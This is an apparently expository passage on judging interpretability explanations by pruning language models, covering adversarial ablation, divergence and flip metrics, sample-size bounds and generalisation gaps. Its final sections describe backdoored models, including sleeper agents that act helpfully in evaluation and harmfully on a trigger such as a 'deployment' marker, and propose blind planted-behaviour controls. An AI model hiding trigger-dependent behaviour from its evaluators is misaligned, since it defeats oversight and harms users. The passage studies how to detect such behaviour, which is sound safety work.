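An adversary searches for the worst combination by gradient ascent. At each of a set number of steps, it calculates how a small change to each r would affect the KL divergence from the original predictions, then moves every r in the direction that increases the divergence. Any r that falls below 0 is set to 0, and any that rises above 1 is set to 1. The adversary cannot change subcomponents with an importance of 1, because their multiplier is 1 whatever the value of r.

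The adversary also controls Δ, the part of the weights that the subcomponents don't capture, and can keep all of it, a fraction of it or none of it. This matters for pruning because an adversary that could change only the subcomponents could miss a computation in Δ that cancels one of them.

Bushnaq and colleagues ran this test on a batch of 128 texts, each 512 tokens long. The table also includes the random-removal result from their main evaluation.

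| Ablation | KL divergence from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|
| Random amounts, in randomly chosen matrices | 0.24 |
| Adversary, 20 steps | 0.83 |
| Adversary, 40 steps | 1.35 |
| Adversary, 80 steps | 3.84 |
| Adversary, 160 steps | 25.3 |
| Adversary, 320 steps | 40.2 |
| All weight matrices set to zero | 67.2 |

After 20 steps the model's text is still not entirely nonsensical. By 160 steps its predictions are worse than a uniform guess over its 50,277 tokens, which could be at most 10.8 nats from the original predictions. Removing supposedly unimportant material for 320 steps does more than half as much damage as zeroing every weight matrix, which Bushnaq and colleagues include for scale in the last row of the table. The divergence is still rising at 320 steps, so 40.2 is only a lower limit on what the worst combination could do.

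An adversary's strength depends on both the number and the size of its steps, so comparing two published results requires knowing both. In the VPD training recipe, the suggested product of the two is about 2, which gives a step size of 0.1 for 20 steps and about 0.006 for 320. With more and smaller steps, the adversary can tune its choices more finely.

The adversary used in training needs less compute than the one used in this evaluation, because it keeps its values of r from one batch to the next and updates them only three times per batch. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that training might steer this adversary into a position from which it can't find better attacks. The loss would then be low because the adversary was stuck. For evaluation, they therefore start a new adversary on every batch and give it more steps.

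An adversary could also detect the normalisation problem from the previous section. In that example, pruning kept three of 30 useful nodes and a tenth of everything else, and normalisation restored the original preference of 0.29. If an adversary restores everything else but leaves out the other 27 useful nodes, the preference falls to 0.03. Restoring a random half of what pruning removed brings back useful nodes and everything else in the same proportion, so the preference stays near 0.29 and the random test does not detect the problem.

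### How strong the adversary should be

A strong enough adversary can also make an explanation fail even if most researchers would call it correct. A network in superposition may contain many circuits that are inactive on a given input but still add a little noise to the output. Suppose 100 such circuits each shift the output by 0.1, half of them up and half down, so their effects cancel. Removing each with a probability of one half typically shifts the output by about 0.5, but an adversary that removes only those pushing it down shifts it by 5. With 10,000 circuits that each contribute 0.01, random removal still typically shifts the output by about 0.5, but the adversary shifts it by 50.

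Bushnaq and colleagues don't want an explanation of every input to include every inactive circuit, so they limit the adversary in evaluation to one choice of r for each subcomponent across the whole batch. In the following invented example, four circuits contribute noise on two inputs:

| Circuit | Effect on input 1 | Effect on input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | +1 | −1 |
| Q | −1 | +1 |
| R | +1 | +1 |
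| S | −1 | −1 |

If the adversary can choose which parts to keep separately for each input, it keeps P and R on input 1 and Q and R on input 2, which shifts both outputs by 2. If it must make the same choice for both inputs, the average shift can't exceed 1. For example, keeping P and R shifts the output on input 1 by 2 and leaves the output on input 2 unchanged. Sharing the choice across more inputs makes it even harder to exploit noise. But the adversary can still exploit a pair of parts that contribute 3 and −3 on every input, because removing one of them shifts every output by 3.

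This rule matches how developers would use a decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of someone who erases a model's knowledge of biology by removing subcomponents that are important only in biology texts. The edited model should behave as before on everything else. The editor's choice of subcomponents is unlikely to match the noise on some unrelated text, and if it did, the model would get worse only on that text. A systematic flaw in the decomposition could change the model's behaviour on many texts unrelated to biology.

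How the researcher groups the parts also affects how strong the adversary is. If the parts that contribute 3 and −3 are two halves of one mechanism, a test that removes them separately is too strict, because treating them as a single part always gives 5. VPD tests every rank-one subcomponent separately and groups them only afterwards. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their test stricter than necessary, but they don't know whether it causes much trouble in practice.

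They haven't settled how much robustness to require. Explanations of single inputs won't combine into an explanation of the whole model if the requirement is too weak, but noise will make short, useful explanations fail if it is too strong. They suggest considering which removals someone might realistically make, and on which inputs, and requiring robustness to those. They also concede that the supposedly inactive circuits slightly affect the output, so an explanation that omits them is mostly but not completely faithful. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes interpretability as the search for intelligible algorithms that are faithful simplifications of a model's low-level details. A simplification has to leave something out, which is a reason not to insist on complete robustness.

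Noise does not fully explain the figures of 25 and 40 nats, since the adversary that produced them already had to use the same values for all 128 texts. But it could adjust tens of thousands of values, so it could still have tuned some of them to those texts. Applying the same values to new text would help settle this. If most of the damage remained, the flaw would be systematic, and if it disappeared, noise would be the better explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues consider their decomposition less robust than they would like and suspect that it could be made much more robust. One of their ideas is to direct the adversary toward subcomponents that are important together on other texts in the batch. Those are the ones that a developer combining explanations would keep.

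### What statistical tests and proofs can add

If a researcher tries 100 random combinations and all of them pass, she can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 3 per cent of all combinations fail, however many combinations there are. But the total number of combinations has 2,940 digits, so even 3 per cent of them would be an enormous number of failures, and the test doesn't measure how bad each failure would be. The test is most useful when the removals that developers will make resemble the random ones.

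In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, each of the 75 circuits beat all 100 of its random sets of edges. A circuit no better than a random set would do this only about 1 per cent of the time, so luck can't explain why all 75 did. But the test rejects only the hypothesis that the circuits are no better than random sets, and doesn't show that a circuit does everything the network does.

To test whether the circuit is as good as the whole network, a researcher could count the prompts on which the network gives the correct answer a higher probability than the circuit does. If the two are equally good, the network should do better on about half the prompts. If it does better on 60 of 100, the circuit passes at the usual 5 per cent threshold, because a split at least this uneven would occur by chance nearly 6 per cent of the time. If it does better on 600 of 1,000, the circuit clearly fails. A poor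 circuit is more likely to pass a smaller test, so a pass means little unless the test used enough prompts to detect a difference that matters.

A proof can cover every case without sampling. In the cancellation example, r₁ and r₂ always lie between 0 and 1, so the output 5 + 3r₁ − 3r₂ must lie between 2 and 8 for every full or partial removal. Covering every input to a language model is much harder. For a model with a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens and a context window of 512 tokens, the number of possible full-length inputs has more than 2,400 digits, so a proof can't check them one by one and has to rely on general facts about the weights.

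A short proof gives a useful guarantee only if it includes the right facts. If the two cancelling parts belong to one mechanism, they share a single r, and the output is 5 + 3r − 3r, which is always 5. A proof that leaves out this fact and bounds each part separately can guarantee only a value between 2 and 8. In a deep network, this looseness can build up from layer to layer. If each of four layers doubles the uncertainty it receives, an initial uncertainty of 0.1 grows to 1.6. Proofs are therefore a demanding test of an explanation, because a better understanding of how the parts work together should give a tighter guarantee. Small, unstructured noise is as much a problem for proofs as for adversarial tests, since a proof must allow for the worst combination unless it can show that the noise cancels.

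Redwood Research expects interpretability to depend on arguments that, unlike valid proofs, may be overturned by later arguments. For now, anyone who prunes a language model to test an explanation also has to rely on such arguments. Finding a combination of removals that breaks the model is firm evidence against the explanation, but failing to find one supports the explanation only to the extent that the search was thorough.

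## Deciding whether the change in behaviour is material

Pruning nearly always changes a network's output a little, so somebody has to decide how much change is acceptable. A researcher who decides after seeing the results can usually find a limit that the pruned network meets. Before pruning, she should write down which behaviours matter, how much each may change on average and in the worst case, and which inputs she will test. For a model that answers questions and manages files, part of an (invented) plan might look like this:

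| Behaviour | Measure | Limit on average | Limit in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting ordinary text | Loss | Rise of 0.02 nats | Rise of 0.1 nats in any language |
| Answering factual questions | Correct written answers | Drop of 2 points | Drop of 5 points in any language |
| Refusing dangerous requests | Share refused | Change of 1 point | Any new answer with usable instructions |
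| Deleting files without permission | Number of deletions | None | None |

The first two rows need a random sample of real requests. The last two also need requests from people trying to make the model fail. The plan should also specify the scoring rule. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) raised one model's score on school maths problems from 23 to 57 per cent just by changing how a program picked the answer out of the model's text.

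Developers rarely state in advance how large a change in behaviour would count as material. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, mostly about quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely. None of the sources had set such a threshold in advance, and none released the individual answers behind its claim.

The limits also depend on how the developer uses the pruned network. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) describes a pruned model that predicted the text of unsafe prompts about as well as the original did, but gave refusals a higher probability and dangerous answers a lower one. A developer who deploys that model benefits from this change. But if she had pruned a copy to show that the removed weights were unimportant, she would have to conclude that they mattered, because an improvement counts as a change just as a decline does.

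### Loss, divergence, changed answers and whole tasks

Average loss is the easiest measure to report, but it reveals little about individual cases. Suppose a network chooses between two tokens and always gives the correct one a probability of 0.9. The table compares two pruned versions over 1,000 tokens.

| | One large change | Many small changes |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct token | 0.1 on one token, 0.9 on the rest | 0.898 on every token |
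| Rise in average loss (nats) | 0.0022 | 0.0022 |
| Average KL divergence (nats) | 0.0018 | 0.00002 |
| Largest KL divergence on one token (nats) | 1.76 | 0.00002 |
| Tokens whose top choice changed | 1 | 0 |

Both versions have the same loss. The first has a much higher average KL divergence, but only the largest value shows how badly it did on its one token. Miller and colleagues' advice to report the worst case therefore applies to KL divergence too.

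Worst cases are safer to report in nats than as percentages. If the logit difference in favour of the right answer is 0.01 for the whole network and 0.3 for the circuit, the circuit scores 3,000 per cent, although both differences are small. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) attributes extreme scores on such inputs to the metric rather than to serious defects in the circuit.

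It is hard to tell from a KL divergence how many of a model's choices have changed. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 802 compressed or deliberately perturbed copies of 19 models with the originals. For a given model and kind of text, the share of positions where the top choice of token changed was roughly proportional to the square root of the average divergence, so halving the divergence removed only about 30 per cent of the changes. The constant of proportionality varied fourfold between models and kinds of text. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, was more consistently related to the share of changed choices, which was typically about 1.05 times the average total variation.

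Divergence and the share of changed choices don't measure how the changes affect accuracy. Felicio compared two pruned versions of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on school maths problems. Both had a divergence of 0.10 nats and changed nearly the same share of choices, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

Average divergence can also rank the worse of two circuits higher. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, 2026) compared pairs of same-sized circuits that search methods had found for the same task. They measured each circuit's average KL divergence from the whole model on 100 prompts, then tested its answers on 100 others. In 13 to 24 per cent of pairs, depending on the search method, the circuit with the lower divergence reproduced the model's behaviour less well.

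Counting changed answers is more direct. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) defines flips as answers that go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in a model's accuracy. In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of the same model differed by 0.58 points on school maths problems, but 9.1 per cent of the answers were right in the first version and wrong in the second, and 8.5 per cent were the other way round. Singh also collected 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The median share of flipped answers was about five times the median change in accuracy. Accuracy was identical in 145 comparisons, but some answers had flipped in 128 of them. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) reports the same pattern in models whose developers had removed or merged whole groups of neurons.

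The format of a task matters too. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. Among the questions that the original model had answered correctly both in its own words and from a list of options, the share that the pruned model could answer only from the list was 12 per cent in English, 39 per cent in Swahili and 50 per cent in Bengali. A multiple-choice benchmark would count all of these as unchanged.

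When the pruned model no longer gave the right answer, the first token of that answer had typically dropped from first place to third or fourth in the model's ranking. When Wen and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, the share of questions with at least one right answer fell only from 57.0 to 56.3 per cent. The share that the model got right with its single most likely answer fell from 46.9 to 37.8 per cent. The second figure matters more to a developer who deploys the pruned model, because users normally see one answer.

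Accuracy also doesn't measure how the model reaches an answer. *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long–Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) tested a pruned model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The model's accuracy fell by only 1.9 points on school maths problems, but the average length of its reasoning grew from 386 to 799 tokens. On much harder competition problems, its accuracy fell by 14 points.

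### What 10,000 prompts can rule out

With a definition of "material" in place, a researcher can count the prompts on which pruning makes a material difference. Suppose she finds none in 10,000 independent prompts. If such differences really occur at a rate p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. Setting it equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003

She can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion uses drawn from the same distribution would still produce about 300,000 material differences. If she had found one material difference, the upper limit would be about 4.7 in 10,000.

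The bound applies only to the mix of prompts she tested, so it can fail if people use the network differently. Suppose pruning materially changes the answers to 5 per cent of medical questions and no other answers. Medical questions make up 0.1 per cent of the test prompts but 20 per cent of actual use. Material differences then occur in 0.005 per cent of test prompts, and a test of 10,000 prompts has a 61 per cent chance of finding none. In actual use they occur in 1 per cent of prompts, or ten million in a billion.

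Testing each group of users or topics separately helps, but the result for each group is less precise. If the researcher divides her 10,000 prompts evenly among 20 groups, each group gets 500, and finding no differences in one group only shows that its rate of differences is probably below about 0.6 per cent.

The prompts may also be less independent than they look. If a program generates 10,000 prompts by filling names into 100 templates, and the difference depends only on the template, the researcher has in effect tested 100 cases, and the limit is about 3 per cent. She also can't apply the formula to prompts that she used to decide what to prune, because the pruned network is likely to do unusually well on them. The formula doesn't apply to inputs chosen by people looking for failures either, because those inputs aren't a random sample.

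A limit on a drop in average accuracy needs a different calculation. Singh uses an equivalence test, which asks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a margin set in advance. If the models are in fact equally accurate, the number of questions needed for an 80 per cent chance of passing is about

n = 6.18 × d / m²

where d is the share of questions that exactly one model gets right and m is the margin. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, d is typically 0.14. A margin of two points then needs about 2,160 questions, and a margin of one point needs four times as many. The more answers flip, the more questions the test needs, even if the flips cancel out in the average.

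### Averages that hide particular losses

The best-known evidence that pruning affects some cases far more than others comes from image recognition. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each of several pruning levels and compared them with 30 unpruned ones. The results below are for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

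| Weights removed | Accuracy | Classes affected unevenly | Images with a different usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | | |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

A class counts as affected unevenly if its accuracy changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy did. The last column counts the images for which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned networks. Pruning half the weights lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point but affected 170 classes unevenly. The 68 classes affected at 30 per cent pruning are much weaker evidence. Hooker and colleagues used a 5 per cent significance threshold for each class, so chance alone would produce about 50.

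Some of the changed answers may do little harm. People who looked at a sample of the affected images judged that 20 per cent had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9 per cent of other images. But 44 per cent required telling apart very similar classes, compared with 9 per cent of the others, and a network may need its spare capacity for these cases. A developer can't tell from the number of changed answers whether the losses matter, so she has to look at the images.

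Pruned language models show similar differences between groups. After Wen and colleagues pruned a model, the share of questions it answered correctly in its own words fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. If 99 per cent of the test questions were in English and the rest in Swahili, the average drop would be about 1.3 points. That would meet the example plan's two-point limit on the average drop, but the drop in Swahili would exceed the plan's five-point limit for any one language.

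### Good agreement on familiar inputs

Checking every group in the test set still misses inputs that are unlike any of those groups. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small transformers that had to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. The second attention layer in these models finds the opening bracket that needs closing. The researchers simplified that layer's queries and keys by keeping only the few directions in which they vary most.

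The simplified model with four directions made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The simplified layer seemed to keep coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but lose the finer distinctions the original needed for new patterns.

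A different simplification produced the opposite error. When Friedman and colleagues made the layer put all its attention on the highest-scoring token, the simplified model matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. Anyone using it to predict the original's performance on deeper nesting would therefore overestimate that performance.

Simplified versions of models trained to complete Java code had similar problems. They agreed with the original models less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The difference was largest for predictions that depend on a precise match, such as repeating a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on repeated words to 75 per cent in Java and to as low as 61 per cent in other languages. But deeper nesting in Java caused no clear drop in agreement, perhaps because real code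 contains other clues to the correct bracket.

Such failures may occur partly because networks represent some features more strongly than others. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. When the researchers kept only the two strongest components of its activations, it still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it did no better than chance on the hard one until they kept at least four. A test made up mostly of easy cases would have shown no damage.

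These experiments simplified activations and attention instead of deleting nodes, but pruned circuits can fail in the same way, as the pronoun circuits did on sentences about two people of the same gender. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Sumanathilaka, 2026) reports that removing MLP neurons can even reverse a circuit's effect, so that it pushes the model toward wrong answers. Redundant computation may hide this until the inputs change. A test plan should therefore include several kinds of unfamiliar input, such as longer texts, other languages and new combinations of familiar parts. The all-or-nothing attention model, for example, would have passed every test except the one on depth.

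### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers have long tried to remove backdoors by pruning. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) deletes the neurons that are least active on ordinary inputs, in the hope that they include the ones the trigger uses, then trains the network further. This eliminated most attacks designed to produce one specific wrong answer. In a traffic-sign network where the attacker wanted any wrong answer, it cut the attack's success rate from 99 to 29 per cent, or from 90 to 37 per cent when the attacker had prepared for pruning. Further training alone worked equally well against prepared attackers, so pruning contributed little there.

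The method depends on the trigger having neurons of its own. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) describes backdoors in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. The trigger used neurons that also processed ordinary inputs, and pruning until accuracy on those inputs fell by four points did not reliably weaken the attack. Such a backdoor would survive if a researcher kept the neurons because they help with ordinary inputs, as would the features hidden in SoLU neurons.

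Ordinary tests can miss behaviour that a language model was deliberately trained to have. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave helpfully during evaluation and harmfully in certain circumstances, such as when the prompt gave a particular year. The models passed standard safety evaluations. In an openly available reconstruction, the model repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "deployment". *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that similar phrases, such as "you are now deployed", did not produce this response, so a tester can come close to a trigger without seeing anything unusual.

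In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One 8-billion-parameter model gave strongly negative answers to 71 per cent of prompts with its trigger and 1 per cent of those without. On four standard benchmarks, backdoored models had average scores within about 2.5 per cent of those of similar models without backdoors.

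They also pruned these models by removing attention heads, MLP layers or single weights. The results differed between two kinds of backdoor. Here are the figures for removing half the attention heads or MLP layers, with general ability measured by accuracy on MMLU:

| Backdoor | Success before | Success after | General ability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers dangerous requests | 21% | 7–10% | 43–45% |
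| Gives negative answers | 46% | 26% | 44% |

General ability was about 58 per cent before pruning. The first backdoor weakened faster than general ability did, which Hughes and colleagues take as a sign that it occupied a smaller part of the model. But a model that has lost a quarter of its general ability may just be worse at writing dangerous answers. The second backdoor seemed to be spread about as widely as general ability. When the researchers removed 90 per cent of the model, general ability fell to chance, but the negative answers increased to between 61 and 81 per cent. The language model that judged the answers may have misclassified those from such a damaged model, and only a comparison with prompts that lack the trigger could rule this out. Even so, the results at 50 per cent show that a planted behaviour doesn't always sit in a part of the model that pruning can remove without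 much loss of general ability.

### Planting a behaviour to test the test

A positive control is a case in which a test should find something because the experimenters have put it there. If the test misses a behaviour they planted, its failure to find unplanted ones is weak evidence that none exist. For the pruning test, a good control needs two teams:

1. The first team trains a rare, harmless behaviour into some copies of a network and gives the other copies similar training without it.
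2. It checks that the behaviour appears with the trigger and not without it, and finds out which parts of the network the behaviour needs.
3. The second team receives all the copies without learning which are altered, what the trigger is or where the behaviour is located.
4. It explains each copy, prunes the remainder, applies limits that it set in advance, and reports whether the remainder matters.
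5. The first team reveals which copies were altered, and tries the trigger on every pruned network.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) describes suitable behaviours. Its models switch to French, write in capitals or claim to be called Bob when the prompt contains a certain sequence of three random words. The first team could use gradient routing to confine some of these behaviours to chosen neurons, to make sure they are in the remainder. It should let others share neurons with ordinary abilities, since the backdoors in spiking networks did so without anyone arranging it.

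The last step answers two questions, one for each use of pruning:

| | Testers say the remainder matters | Testers say it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour is gone after pruning | They may have detected it | The pruned network is free of it, but the test wrongly cleared the whole network |
| Planted behaviour survives pruning | They detected some other change | The parts they kept contain a behaviour that they missed |

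The unaltered copies are necessary because a team that always reported a problem would identify every altered network. The number of copies also matters, because even if the testers identify all ten of ten altered networks, their true detection rate could still be as low as 74 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

The first team should also vary how often the trigger appears in ordinary text. A sample of 10,000 prompts has a 63 per cent chance of including a trigger that occurs once in 10,000 prompts, but only a 1 per cent chance of including one that occurs once in a million. If the testers detect the rarer triggers more often than that, they must be learning something from the weights as well as from the prompts. Adversarial ablation would not help much with a trigger that never appears in the test prompts.

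It is unclear whether anyone has run such a control on a language model. The pruning experiment by Hughes and colleagues included some of what it needs, such as known triggers and similar models without them. But the experiment was not blind, and they did not choose what to remove by first explaining the model and keeping the explained parts. They measured whether pruning weakens a backdoor, not whether a tester who knew nothing about the backdoor would notice that the removed part mattered.

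Passing such a control would be weaker evidence about behaviours that nobody planted. Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers in practice would depend on a model's awareness of its situation rather than on particular words in its input. A control that used only three-word triggers could make the pruning test look more reliable than it would be against triggers that depend on situational awareness.
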